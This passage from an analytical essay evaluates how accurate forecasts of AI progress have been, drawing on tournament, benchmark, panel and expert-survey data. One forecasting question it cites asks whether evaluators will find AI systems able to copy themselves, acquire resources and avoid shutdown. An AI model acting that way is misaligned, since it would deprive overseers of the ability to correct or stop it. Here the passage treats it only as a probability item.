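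Strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near one, and four months of argument barely moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the peer-reviewed version of the original report, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues interpret this as a psychological effect of long horizons. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when the outcome was less likely to embarrass them. That may be right, but someone who sincerely expected dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also make extreme forecasts only about the distant future.

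The disagreement is also only partly about how fast AI will improve. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or something equally transformative, would exist by 2070. AI experts gave 20%. When asked to assume that it would, superforecasters gave a median chance of 1% for human extinction by 2100, and experts gave 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents' medians were 0.225% and 2%. Agreeing on when such AI arrives would shrink the gap from a factor of nine to a factor of six. The remaining gap comes from different views about what would happen after it arrives, on which benchmark scores have little bearing.

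A later study by the institute looked for short-term questions whose answers would narrow the disagreement between the two sides. It recruited 22 people, split between a concerned group with a median risk estimate of about 25% by 2100 and sceptics with a median of 0.1%. Each person spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The best question for 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One question was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a yes would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave a yes only about a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their minds.

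Both groups in that study gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI (a category broader than extinction) within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement is about when the danger would come, which is hard to test with questions that resolve within a few years.

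### The questions that come due in 2030

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the tournament. The AI questions include US spending on computing research, the share of people working or looking for work in the OECD's mostly rich member countries, and the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services. Others cover global temperature, solar and wind power, hydrogen costs, carbon capture, deadly epidemics and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute will then be able to check whether people who were accurate at two or three years are still accurate at eight.

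One question is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* shows that only five AI experts answered. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one (0.99 to 0.91), so it would hardly change anyone's view of either group. The outcome also depends on Bostrom's judgement and on whether he chooses to announce it.

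Participants also predicted when a single AI system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median for the nine AI experts who answered was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. If a system first met all four conditions in 2030, that date would fall outside the superforecasters' interval and just inside the experts'. If no system has met them by then, it could be because none is capable enough or because nobody has tested a capable one on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

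The 2030 questions about AI catastrophe will be almost useless for comparing the two groups' accuracy. If there is no catastrophe by 2030, superforecasters will have given that outcome a 99.99% chance and experts 99.65%. Both groups expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2030. At a constant yearly risk, the superforecasters' 0.0001% chance of extinction by 2030 would grow to only 0.001% by 2100, but their actual estimate for 2100 was almost 400 times that.

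## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores made one to five years ahead

Benchmark scores allow a cleaner test of how accuracy changes with time to resolution, because researchers can ask forecasters to predict scores on the same benchmark for several dates at once.

In August 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two were MATH and MMLU, which also appeared in the 2022 tournament. The other two were Something Something v2, which tests video recognition, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system can classify images altered to fool it.

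MATH looked especially hard at the time. The best system solved 6.9% of its problems, while computer science students solved 40% to 90%. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, quotes the benchmark's creators as saying that accuracy rose very slowly with model size.

| Benchmark | Date | Forecast | Best result | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
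| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% interval |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | Above even the range for 2025 |
| MATH | June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% | Above even the range for 2025 |
| MATH | June 2025 | 52% | About 97% | Above the range of roughly 40–60% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| Video recognition | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside the interval, towards the top |
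| Altered images | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside the interval, towards the bottom |

By June 2022, AI had almost reached the MATH score that forecasters expected for 2025. The highest score to date can't go down, so the 2023 result is also a minimum for 2024. The 2025 result is less certain because it comes from a 500-problem subset that developers adopted after scores on the full set neared the maximum. A matching Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed in June 2025 and still had no official resolution that October.

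Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some intervals were narrower than the forecasters wanted. The prizes were also small, at about $20 per participant for each question. But neither problem explains the miss on MATH. Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They could enter any distribution, and the June 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

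The size of the first-year miss depended on luck. Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the question was due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the announcement had come a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. One-year forecasts are generally more sensitive than four-year forecasts to the timing of a single release.

### Better forecasts at the same horizon

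The next round of one-year forecasts was much more accurate. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered personal forecasts for June 2023, and reviewed them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th. The Metaculus community's forecasts were slightly better. The MATH result was slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this round as another underestimate.

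The MATH result fell within the range of Hypermind's updated forecasts, but their MMLU forecast was much too low. In July 2022, their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74.2%. One participant guessed that showing people the current score had anchored the less informed forecasters to it.

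Both rounds had horizons of about a year, so the improvement came from what people learned in between. After Minerva, forecasters knew that a score could jump by 43 points. Steinhardt also listed possible sources of further gains, such as better prompting and training on more mathematics. Most of these improvements happened, although Steinhardt had expected only some of them to. The list left out one source, the additional data that larger models would be trained on.

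The rules for which results count can matter as much as any of these improvements. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* copies Hypermind's rule excluding models trained specifically on that benchmark's data. On MATH, the paper with the 69.6% result also described a method that scored about ten points higher, but Steinhardt excluded it because it used training data that the question didn't allow. Two months later, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3%, and people argued about whether a mathematics test should allow calculators.

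### One-year and four-year errors in log-odds

The error on MATH hardly depends on the horizon when measured in percentage points. It was 38 points for 2022, 49 for 2023 and 45 for 2025. But the 2025 error was nearly as large as possible, because a forecast of 52% can be too low by at most 48 points.

Log-odds remove the ceiling. For a score p, the log-odds are

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

the logarithm of the ratio of problems solved to problems failed. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each extra unit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. Going from 2% to 4% is a rise of 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% is a rise of 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% is a rise of only 0.20.

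| Forecast for | Years ahead | Error in percentage points | Error in log-odds | True ratio of solved to failed ÷ forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0.9 | 38 | 1.9 | 7 |
| June 2023 | 1.9 | 49 | 2.2 | 9 |
| June 2025 | 3.9 | 45 | 3.5 | 33 |

On this scale the error grew at every step, and the four-year error was 1.8 times the one-year error. Both of the simple patterns described earlier would give more growth. If the forecast growth rate had been wrong by a constant amount, the error would have grown more than fourfold, and if the errors added each year had been independent, it would typically have doubled. Because of Minerva, over half of the final error was already present in June 2022.

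The forecasters also expected too little growth after that. They expected the log-odds to rise by 2.0 from June 2022 to June 2025, but the actual rise was 3.6. If they had known about Minerva but expected the same growth afterwards, they would have forecast about 88% for 2025. That forecast would have been too low by only 9 percentage points, but by 1.6 in log-odds.

The four-year error is quite sensitive to the exact score. It would be 2.9 if the score were 95% instead of 97.3%, and 4.5 if the score were 99%. A few mistakes in the answer key could therefore change the error a lot. I trust the finding that the error grew, but not the exact ratio of 1.8.

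*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) deals with ceilings more generally by using results from many benchmarks to place models on one capability scale. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend for three years gives a rise of 1.65 units, with a range of 1.35 to 2.0 from uncertainty in the rate alone. According to the paper, this extrapolation leaves out whatever drives the trend, so progress could slow. The Hypermind forecasts show that progress can also speed up.

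### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast how AI would do in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety, but much less common elsewhere.

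| Benchmark | Best score when asked | After OpenAI's o3 model | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |

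OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some people forecast FrontierMath from a starting score of 2% and others from 24%. The median forecast of 40% was nearly perfect, but it combines both groups' forecasts, and its accuracy was probably partly luck.

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a reference solution by human experts. According to AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), the median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours and the 90th percentile was 1.22. By that standard, respondents expected AI to get close to the best humans within a year. AI did, scoring 1.13, although on only five of the seven tasks. Some respondents forecast scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82, apparently unaware that the scores had a maximum.

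The median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was 7 points off, while assuming no change from o3's score would have been 9 points off, so the forecast's skill against that baseline was 0.23. The median forecast for Cybench was more informative even though it was 20 points off, because assuming no change would have been 47 points off, which gives a skill of 0.57.

Epoch AI thinks respondents went wrong on Cybench because many didn't extrapolate the existing trend and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. On SWE-Bench Verified, they expected scores to rise quickly to about 90%, as scores on other benchmarks had. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made almost the same mistake with a statistical forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They predicted 87% by the start of 2026 and warned that this might be too low,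 because their method ignored recent gains from letting models think for longer.

In log-odds, the errors on the four percentage benchmarks were 0.03, 0.55, 0.57 and 1.03, all well below the Hypermind forecasters' first-year error of 1.9 on MATH. The respondents' confidence in fast progress may explain some of this success. But respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster progress than those with longer timelines and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could easily be chance.

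### Revenue and risk levels at one year

The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of this miss came from old data. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's starting value, while revenue grew to about 4.8 times the true one. If respondents had forecast the same growth from the correct value, their median would have been about $22 billion. On a ratio scale, the starting value and the growth rate could each account for about half of the error. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, because many respondents who explained their forecasts seemed to expect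 revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling the correct starting value gives only $19.2 billion.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as always saying 50%, though three related questions are very little evidence. Many respondents expected that models wouldn't give people with only basic training useful help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

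The forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. In the same survey and over the same horizon, they underestimated revenue. Epoch AI suggests that real-world effects are harder to forecast partly because there is less good data to extrapolate.

### A monthly panel

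The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks a fixed group of people for new forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. "Expert" is a broad category. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were on the staff of policy research organisations.

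AI models reached some of the scores the panel forecast for 2030 almost immediately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts, made between 20 November and 20 December 2025, of the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

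A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems in the set, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in 20, so this result alone is weaker evidence than it sounds. But by the end of 2025 the best score had risen to 53%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That is much higher than luck on 15 problems could plausibly explain.

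The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Only 23% of its experts expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most panellists and forecast a best score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

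Todd's error on FrontierMath by September was 3.5 in log-odds, the same as the Hypermind forecasters' error on MATH after almost four years. AI Digest's respondents answered about eight months before Todd, yet they forecast a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd did for the end of 2026. In these comparisons, accuracy depended at least as much on who made the forecast and when as on how far ahead it was.

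The panel's most recent forecasts of this kind are about METR's task length, this time the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026:

| Group | Task length at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
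| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The best model had a task length of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This result passed the public's median for the end of the year and almost reached the other two medians. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October thought his forecast was on track.

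The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about 216 days from April to December, close to METR's long-run estimate of 196. If task length at 80% success grows at the same rate as at 50%, METR's estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 would give about 5.8 hours, and its estimate for those released since 2024 would give about 11. The panel's medians therefore seem closer to the long-run trend than Todd's, which seems to match the more recent one.

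The longer-range forecasts also point to a slowdown. If task length kept growing at the rate implied by the experts' 2026 median, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027, but their median date for that length was 2030. The two medians can come from different people, so individual experts weren't necessarily inconsistent. Still, the gap suggests that many experts expected growth to slow after 2026, and the public expected this even more strongly.

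Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had done better than the panel in October 2025, when it used a simple trend line to project parity in late 2026.

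### Superforecasters, experts, company leaders and the public

Todd compared these groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months.

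Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

The finding that superforecasters were less accurate than experts is less certain than the finding that both groups expected progress to be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups gave similar answers to most LEAP questions in late 2025, and that experts expected more progress where they differed. But by spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years earlier than experts did. They also expected the fastest progress on ForecastBench. Superforecasters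 may have updated their forecasts more after being wrong.

Company leaders' forecasts are harder to score because their public statements seldom include probabilities. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public predictions about that year, found that most overestimated AI. This could be because people tend to remember the boldest claims. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress overall than occurred, though it underestimated revenue. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Todd later estimated 70–90%.

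People asked for careful probabilities in 2025 mostly underestimated AI progress, while people whose predictions about 2025 made headlines mostly overestimated it.

### One shared error or many

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about forecasting, calls the field of AI "a forecasting anomaly" where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet they too have underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, for example, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. If Alexander is right, general forecasting skill isn't enough to predict AI progress, whether the forecaster is a human or an AI.

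Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think there is a problem. The best argument for their view is that many misses may come from a single mistake. If ten median forecasts had independent errors, the chance of all ten being too low would be 1 in 1,024. Now suppose that each error is instead the difference between the forecast's own random draw and a draw shared by all ten, with every draw coming from the same distribution. All ten forecasts will be too low whenever the shared draw is the lowest of the eleven, which has a chance of 1 in 11. That isn't surprising enough to conclude that forecasters are biased.

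The benchmark forecasts are probably related, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and task length all improve when a company releases a better reasoning model. Todd attributes many of the misses to one mistake, failing to expect the faster progress since 2024 to continue. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated equal percentage-point rises as equal progress, which made a jump from 2% to 4% look much smaller than it was.

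Counting periods seems more useful than counting questions. Forecasts made in 2021 for 2022 were much too low on MATH and too low on MMLU. A year later, Steinhardt and Metaculus were about right. AI Digest's respondents were close on most benchmarks for 2025, and then the LEAP panel was much too low again. Forecasts were poor in two of the four periods, and each period had different forecasters, so this record can't establish a permanent bias.

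All the large misses on capability were forecasts that were too low. The forecasts that were too high, on SWE-Bench Verified and on altered images, were wrong by much less. If the medians had been right and only the ranges too narrow, some forecasts should also have been far too high.

Part of that imbalance comes from scoring forecasts early. A record score never falls, so a forecast for 2030 can prove too low in 2026 but can't prove too high until 2030. Because of this censoring, the LEAP panel's 2030 forecasts that have already failed are a biased sample and give little indication of how the rest will do. Early scoring can't explain the misses on MATH, because those forecasts had reached their dates.

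If the problem is one mistaken growth rate, forecasters should be able to correct it. Todd reports making this correction by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. Forecasters can also overcorrect. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, and by October Todd thought it might be too high.

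## Surveys of AI researchers and the milestones that have come due

The benchmark forecasts that have resolved were made at most four years ahead. In 2016, AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from winning at poker to writing a bestselling novel. More than ten years later, their forecasts are among the very few about AI that anyone can score at a horizon of over five years.

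Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for 2016, 738 for 2022, 2,778 for 2023 and 1,580 for the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in 2026. The first two rounds went to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 round added four more venues. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

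A low response rate matters if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions, including paying respondents and mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation. It also compares people who replied in 2023 with people who didn't. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and those who did reply expected human-level AI sooner than other respondents, so their underrepresentation would make the published dates slightly too late. The known differences between groups seem small compared with the effects of question wording.

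### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Half the respondents gave years for three fixed probabilities, and half gave probabilities for three fixed periods, which for most tasks were 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

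Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. The choice of curve matters most for respondents who think a milestone is far away. Suppose a respondent gives a 20% chance within 50 years, and the analyst has to estimate when the chance would reach 50%. The respondent's answer doesn't determine which curve is right. If the chance that the milestone arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, is constant, the estimate is 155 years. If that yearly chance grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the estimate is 88 years.

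Averaging can also produce a date that nobody gave. If two people each assume a constant yearly risk, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 100, the average of their curves reaches 50% after 26 years, because most of the early rise comes from the first person's curve. The average of their medians is 55 years.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) avoided both problems by using the median of the respondents' own dates for each milestone. The survey asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a top laboratory could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Levermore therefore counted a task as feasible by February 2022, five and a half years after the survey, if AI had publicly done it by February 2023.

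Levermore avoided censoring by checking all 32 milestones at that date, whether or not AI had reached them. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected AI to meet about nine by then, and it had met ten. The experts' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore rounded probabilities down to the nearest one the experts had given, so a milestone with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10% at any point in between.

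Levermore tested whether the experts had been too cautious or too bold by recalculating the score with all their predicted waits made 1.2 or 1.5 times longer or shorter. The resulting scores were between 0.24 and 0.29, all worse than the original score, so the experts were about right on the overall pace.

The score of 0.21 is not very impressive, because giving every milestone the same 31% chance, the share that AI had actually met, also scores 0.21. Nobody knew that share in 2016, so getting it right was an achievement. But the forecasts show almost no skill beyond that, so they contained little information about which milestones would come first. Randomly reassigning the forecasts to different milestones gives an average score of 0.27, and about one in nine of the possible shuffles does at least as well as the real forecasts. Levermore thought the forecasts contained some information about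 the order based on a single shuffle, which scored 0.31, worse than average.

The verdicts are also partly subjective. Levermore changed two of them after publication, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21, and gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for the number of milestones met. Other graders disagreed about translation, sorting and programming.

### Did experts miss the distant milestones by more?

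Levermore's verdicts can be used to compare milestones that experts expected soon with those they expected later. The expected numbers in the table come from drawing straight lines between each milestone's 10%, 50% and 90% dates and reading off the probability at five and a half years.

| Median wait forecast in 2016 | Milestones | Expected by the cut-off | Met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5.5 years | 8 | 5.1 | 4 |
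| 6 to 8.5 years | 5 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 years | 15 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 20 years or more | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |

The total was accurate because two opposite errors offset each other. AI progress was a little slower than forecast on the milestones due within nine years and much faster than forecast on those due in ten. If the fifteen ten-year milestones were independent, the chance of six or more arriving this early would be about 2%.

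The milestones weren't independent, though, and a milestone's subject seems to matter more than its distance. The forecasts implied that AI would meet about four of the ten milestones about playing games or controlling robots, but it met only one, poker. They implied that AI would meet between three and four of the thirteen about language and programming, and it met seven, most of them through language models. The experts happened to give many language tasks a median of ten years and many games a median of about five, so unexpected progress in language models looks like an effect of the forecast horizon.

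The milestones that were not met on time were mostly games. Experts had given a median of four years for AI to beat the best humans at Angry Birds, five to beat the best StarCraft players, and five to beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of training. They had also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans within five and a half years. None of this had happened by February 2023. Scott Alexander, who graded the same list for Asterisk, found that only the Angry Birds result fell outside the experts' 90% limits.

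### The list in December 2026

Alexander also gave a year for each milestone that AI had met by 2023. The table adds two mathematical milestones from 2026 and shows the percentile of the 2016 forecast at which each milestone arrived. A low percentile means the milestone came earlier than expected.

| Milestone | Year met | Median forecast | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 50th |
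| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020–21 | 60th |
| Build a 3D scene from a video | 2021 | 2026 | 10th |
| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 21st |
| Transcribe speech as well as a human | 2022 | 2026 | 18th |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2022 | 2021 | 58th |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2021 | 58th |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2022 | 2026 | 18th |
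| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 23rd |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2022 | 2026 | 18th |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 50th |
| Prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2026 | 2066 | 10th |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 2026 at the latest | 2051 | About 7th |

The evidence for the last two rows is Todd's report that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. The survey was only about what was feasible, and a laboratory with such a system could surely match the best students in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. The theorem milestone is more debatable. Levermore summarizes it as "Prove and generate top theorems", but people had posed the problems that AI solved, so a strict judge might not count it as met until AI also routinely chooses which theorems to prove.

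Eight of these thirteen milestones came before the experts' median and three came after it. But the table leaves out every overdue milestone, so this doesn't show that the experts were too cautious.

The forecasts imply that AI would meet 18 or 19 of the 32 milestones within ten years of the survey. The 13 counted as met fall short of that unless AI has also met five or six of the other 19, which it may well have. Current models can probably translate as well as a fluent amateur, read aloud convincingly, recognise a new object from one labelled picture and handle a bank's telephone calls, which would bring the total to 17. Nobody seems to have regraded the whole list since 2023, and the verdicts on songs, games and robots may be out of date.

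The count is clearer for the most distant milestones. Four milestones had medians of 20 years or more. The experts' forecasts implied about a one-in-three chance that at least one of these would arrive within ten years, and at least two did. If the four were independent, the chance of at least two arriving would be about 4%. Since both are about mathematics, it makes more sense to treat them as one event, to which the experts gave roughly a 10% chance. This is some evidence that the experts placed distant milestones too far away, but one surprise in one subject isn't enough to establish it.

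### Why the 2022 round looks so much worse

Grace repeated the survey with the same questions in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. When Alexander graded those answers the next year, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the new median forecast and none had arrived later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early.

Nine milestones arrived early and none arrived late, but this imbalance is mostly due to censoring. The earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late in 2023. The number of early arrivals is stronger evidence against the experts' forecasts. If every milestone had had a 10% chance of arriving by the time Alexander graded the list, about three of the 32 would have arrived, rather than nine.

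Three of the nine milestones had already happened before the survey. Grace had kept them to match the 2016 questions, and respondents still expected them to take years. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the 2022 median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Perhaps some respondents assumed that a question about an existing ability must mean something harder. That wouldn't explain the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. But those five all depended on one product, so they are closer to one forecasting mistake than five.

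Alexander's explanation is that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and give about the same number whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if the researchers had always given the same number, and would not have moved without new information if they had been forecasting a fixed date. The habit did no harm in 2016, when "medium-hard" tasks happened to be five to ten years away, but by 2022 many of them were months away. The good result for 2016 may therefore be partly due to the timing of Grace's first survey.

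### The same question in different words

Since the first round, Grace has tested how much question wording affects the answers. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outperform people at every task, gave a median of 40 years. Respondents asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. At a constant yearly risk, 30% in 40 years implies a median of 78 years, so asking for a probability almost doubled the implied time to HLMI.

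The effect also appears on nearer and more concrete questions. When researchers were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of producing a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the median answer was in ten years, but when they were asked for the probability within ten years, the median was 27.5%. But Levermore checked ten milestones and found that asking for a probability gave a later forecast than asking for a date on five, the same forecast on three and an earlier one on two.

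Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. The survey also covered "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the answers were 2061 for all tasks and 2138 for all occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap among the 2,778 respondents of 2023, with medians of 2047 and 2116.

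The order of the questions may have contributed to the disagreement. Respondents reached the question about all occupations after a list of particular jobs, and people who have just thought about a surgeon's work may find it harder to imagine automating everything. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight and obtained a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is a reasonable way to report the disagreement, but it doesn't show which answer respondents would keep if someone pointed out the inconsistency.

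The effects of how the question is asked are about as large as the errors in the forecasts checked so far. The six milestones that arrived earlier than the experts' median forecast of ten years took five or six years, so that forecast was too long by a factor of a little under two. Asking for a probability changed the HLMI estimate by a factor of 1.9. Asking about occupations changed it by a factor of 2.7 in 2016 and 3.9 in 2023.

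The 2016 experts' good score also depends on how the questions were worded, since Levermore scored only the respondents who named years. Multiplying their predicted waits by 1.5 worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.27, and on some questions, asking for a probability instead lengthened the predicted waits by more than that. The other half of the respondents gave ten-year probabilities that came due in 2026. Scoring those would show how much of the apparent accuracy came from the way the question was asked.

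Reports sometimes misstate what a survey asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. It first published the average answer, 23%, as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the text after a reader objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. The two numbers can differ widely. If the experts were certain that progress would be slower but thought that 23% of panellists would misjudge it, the average answer would still be 23%.

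### When would AI solve a famous open problem?

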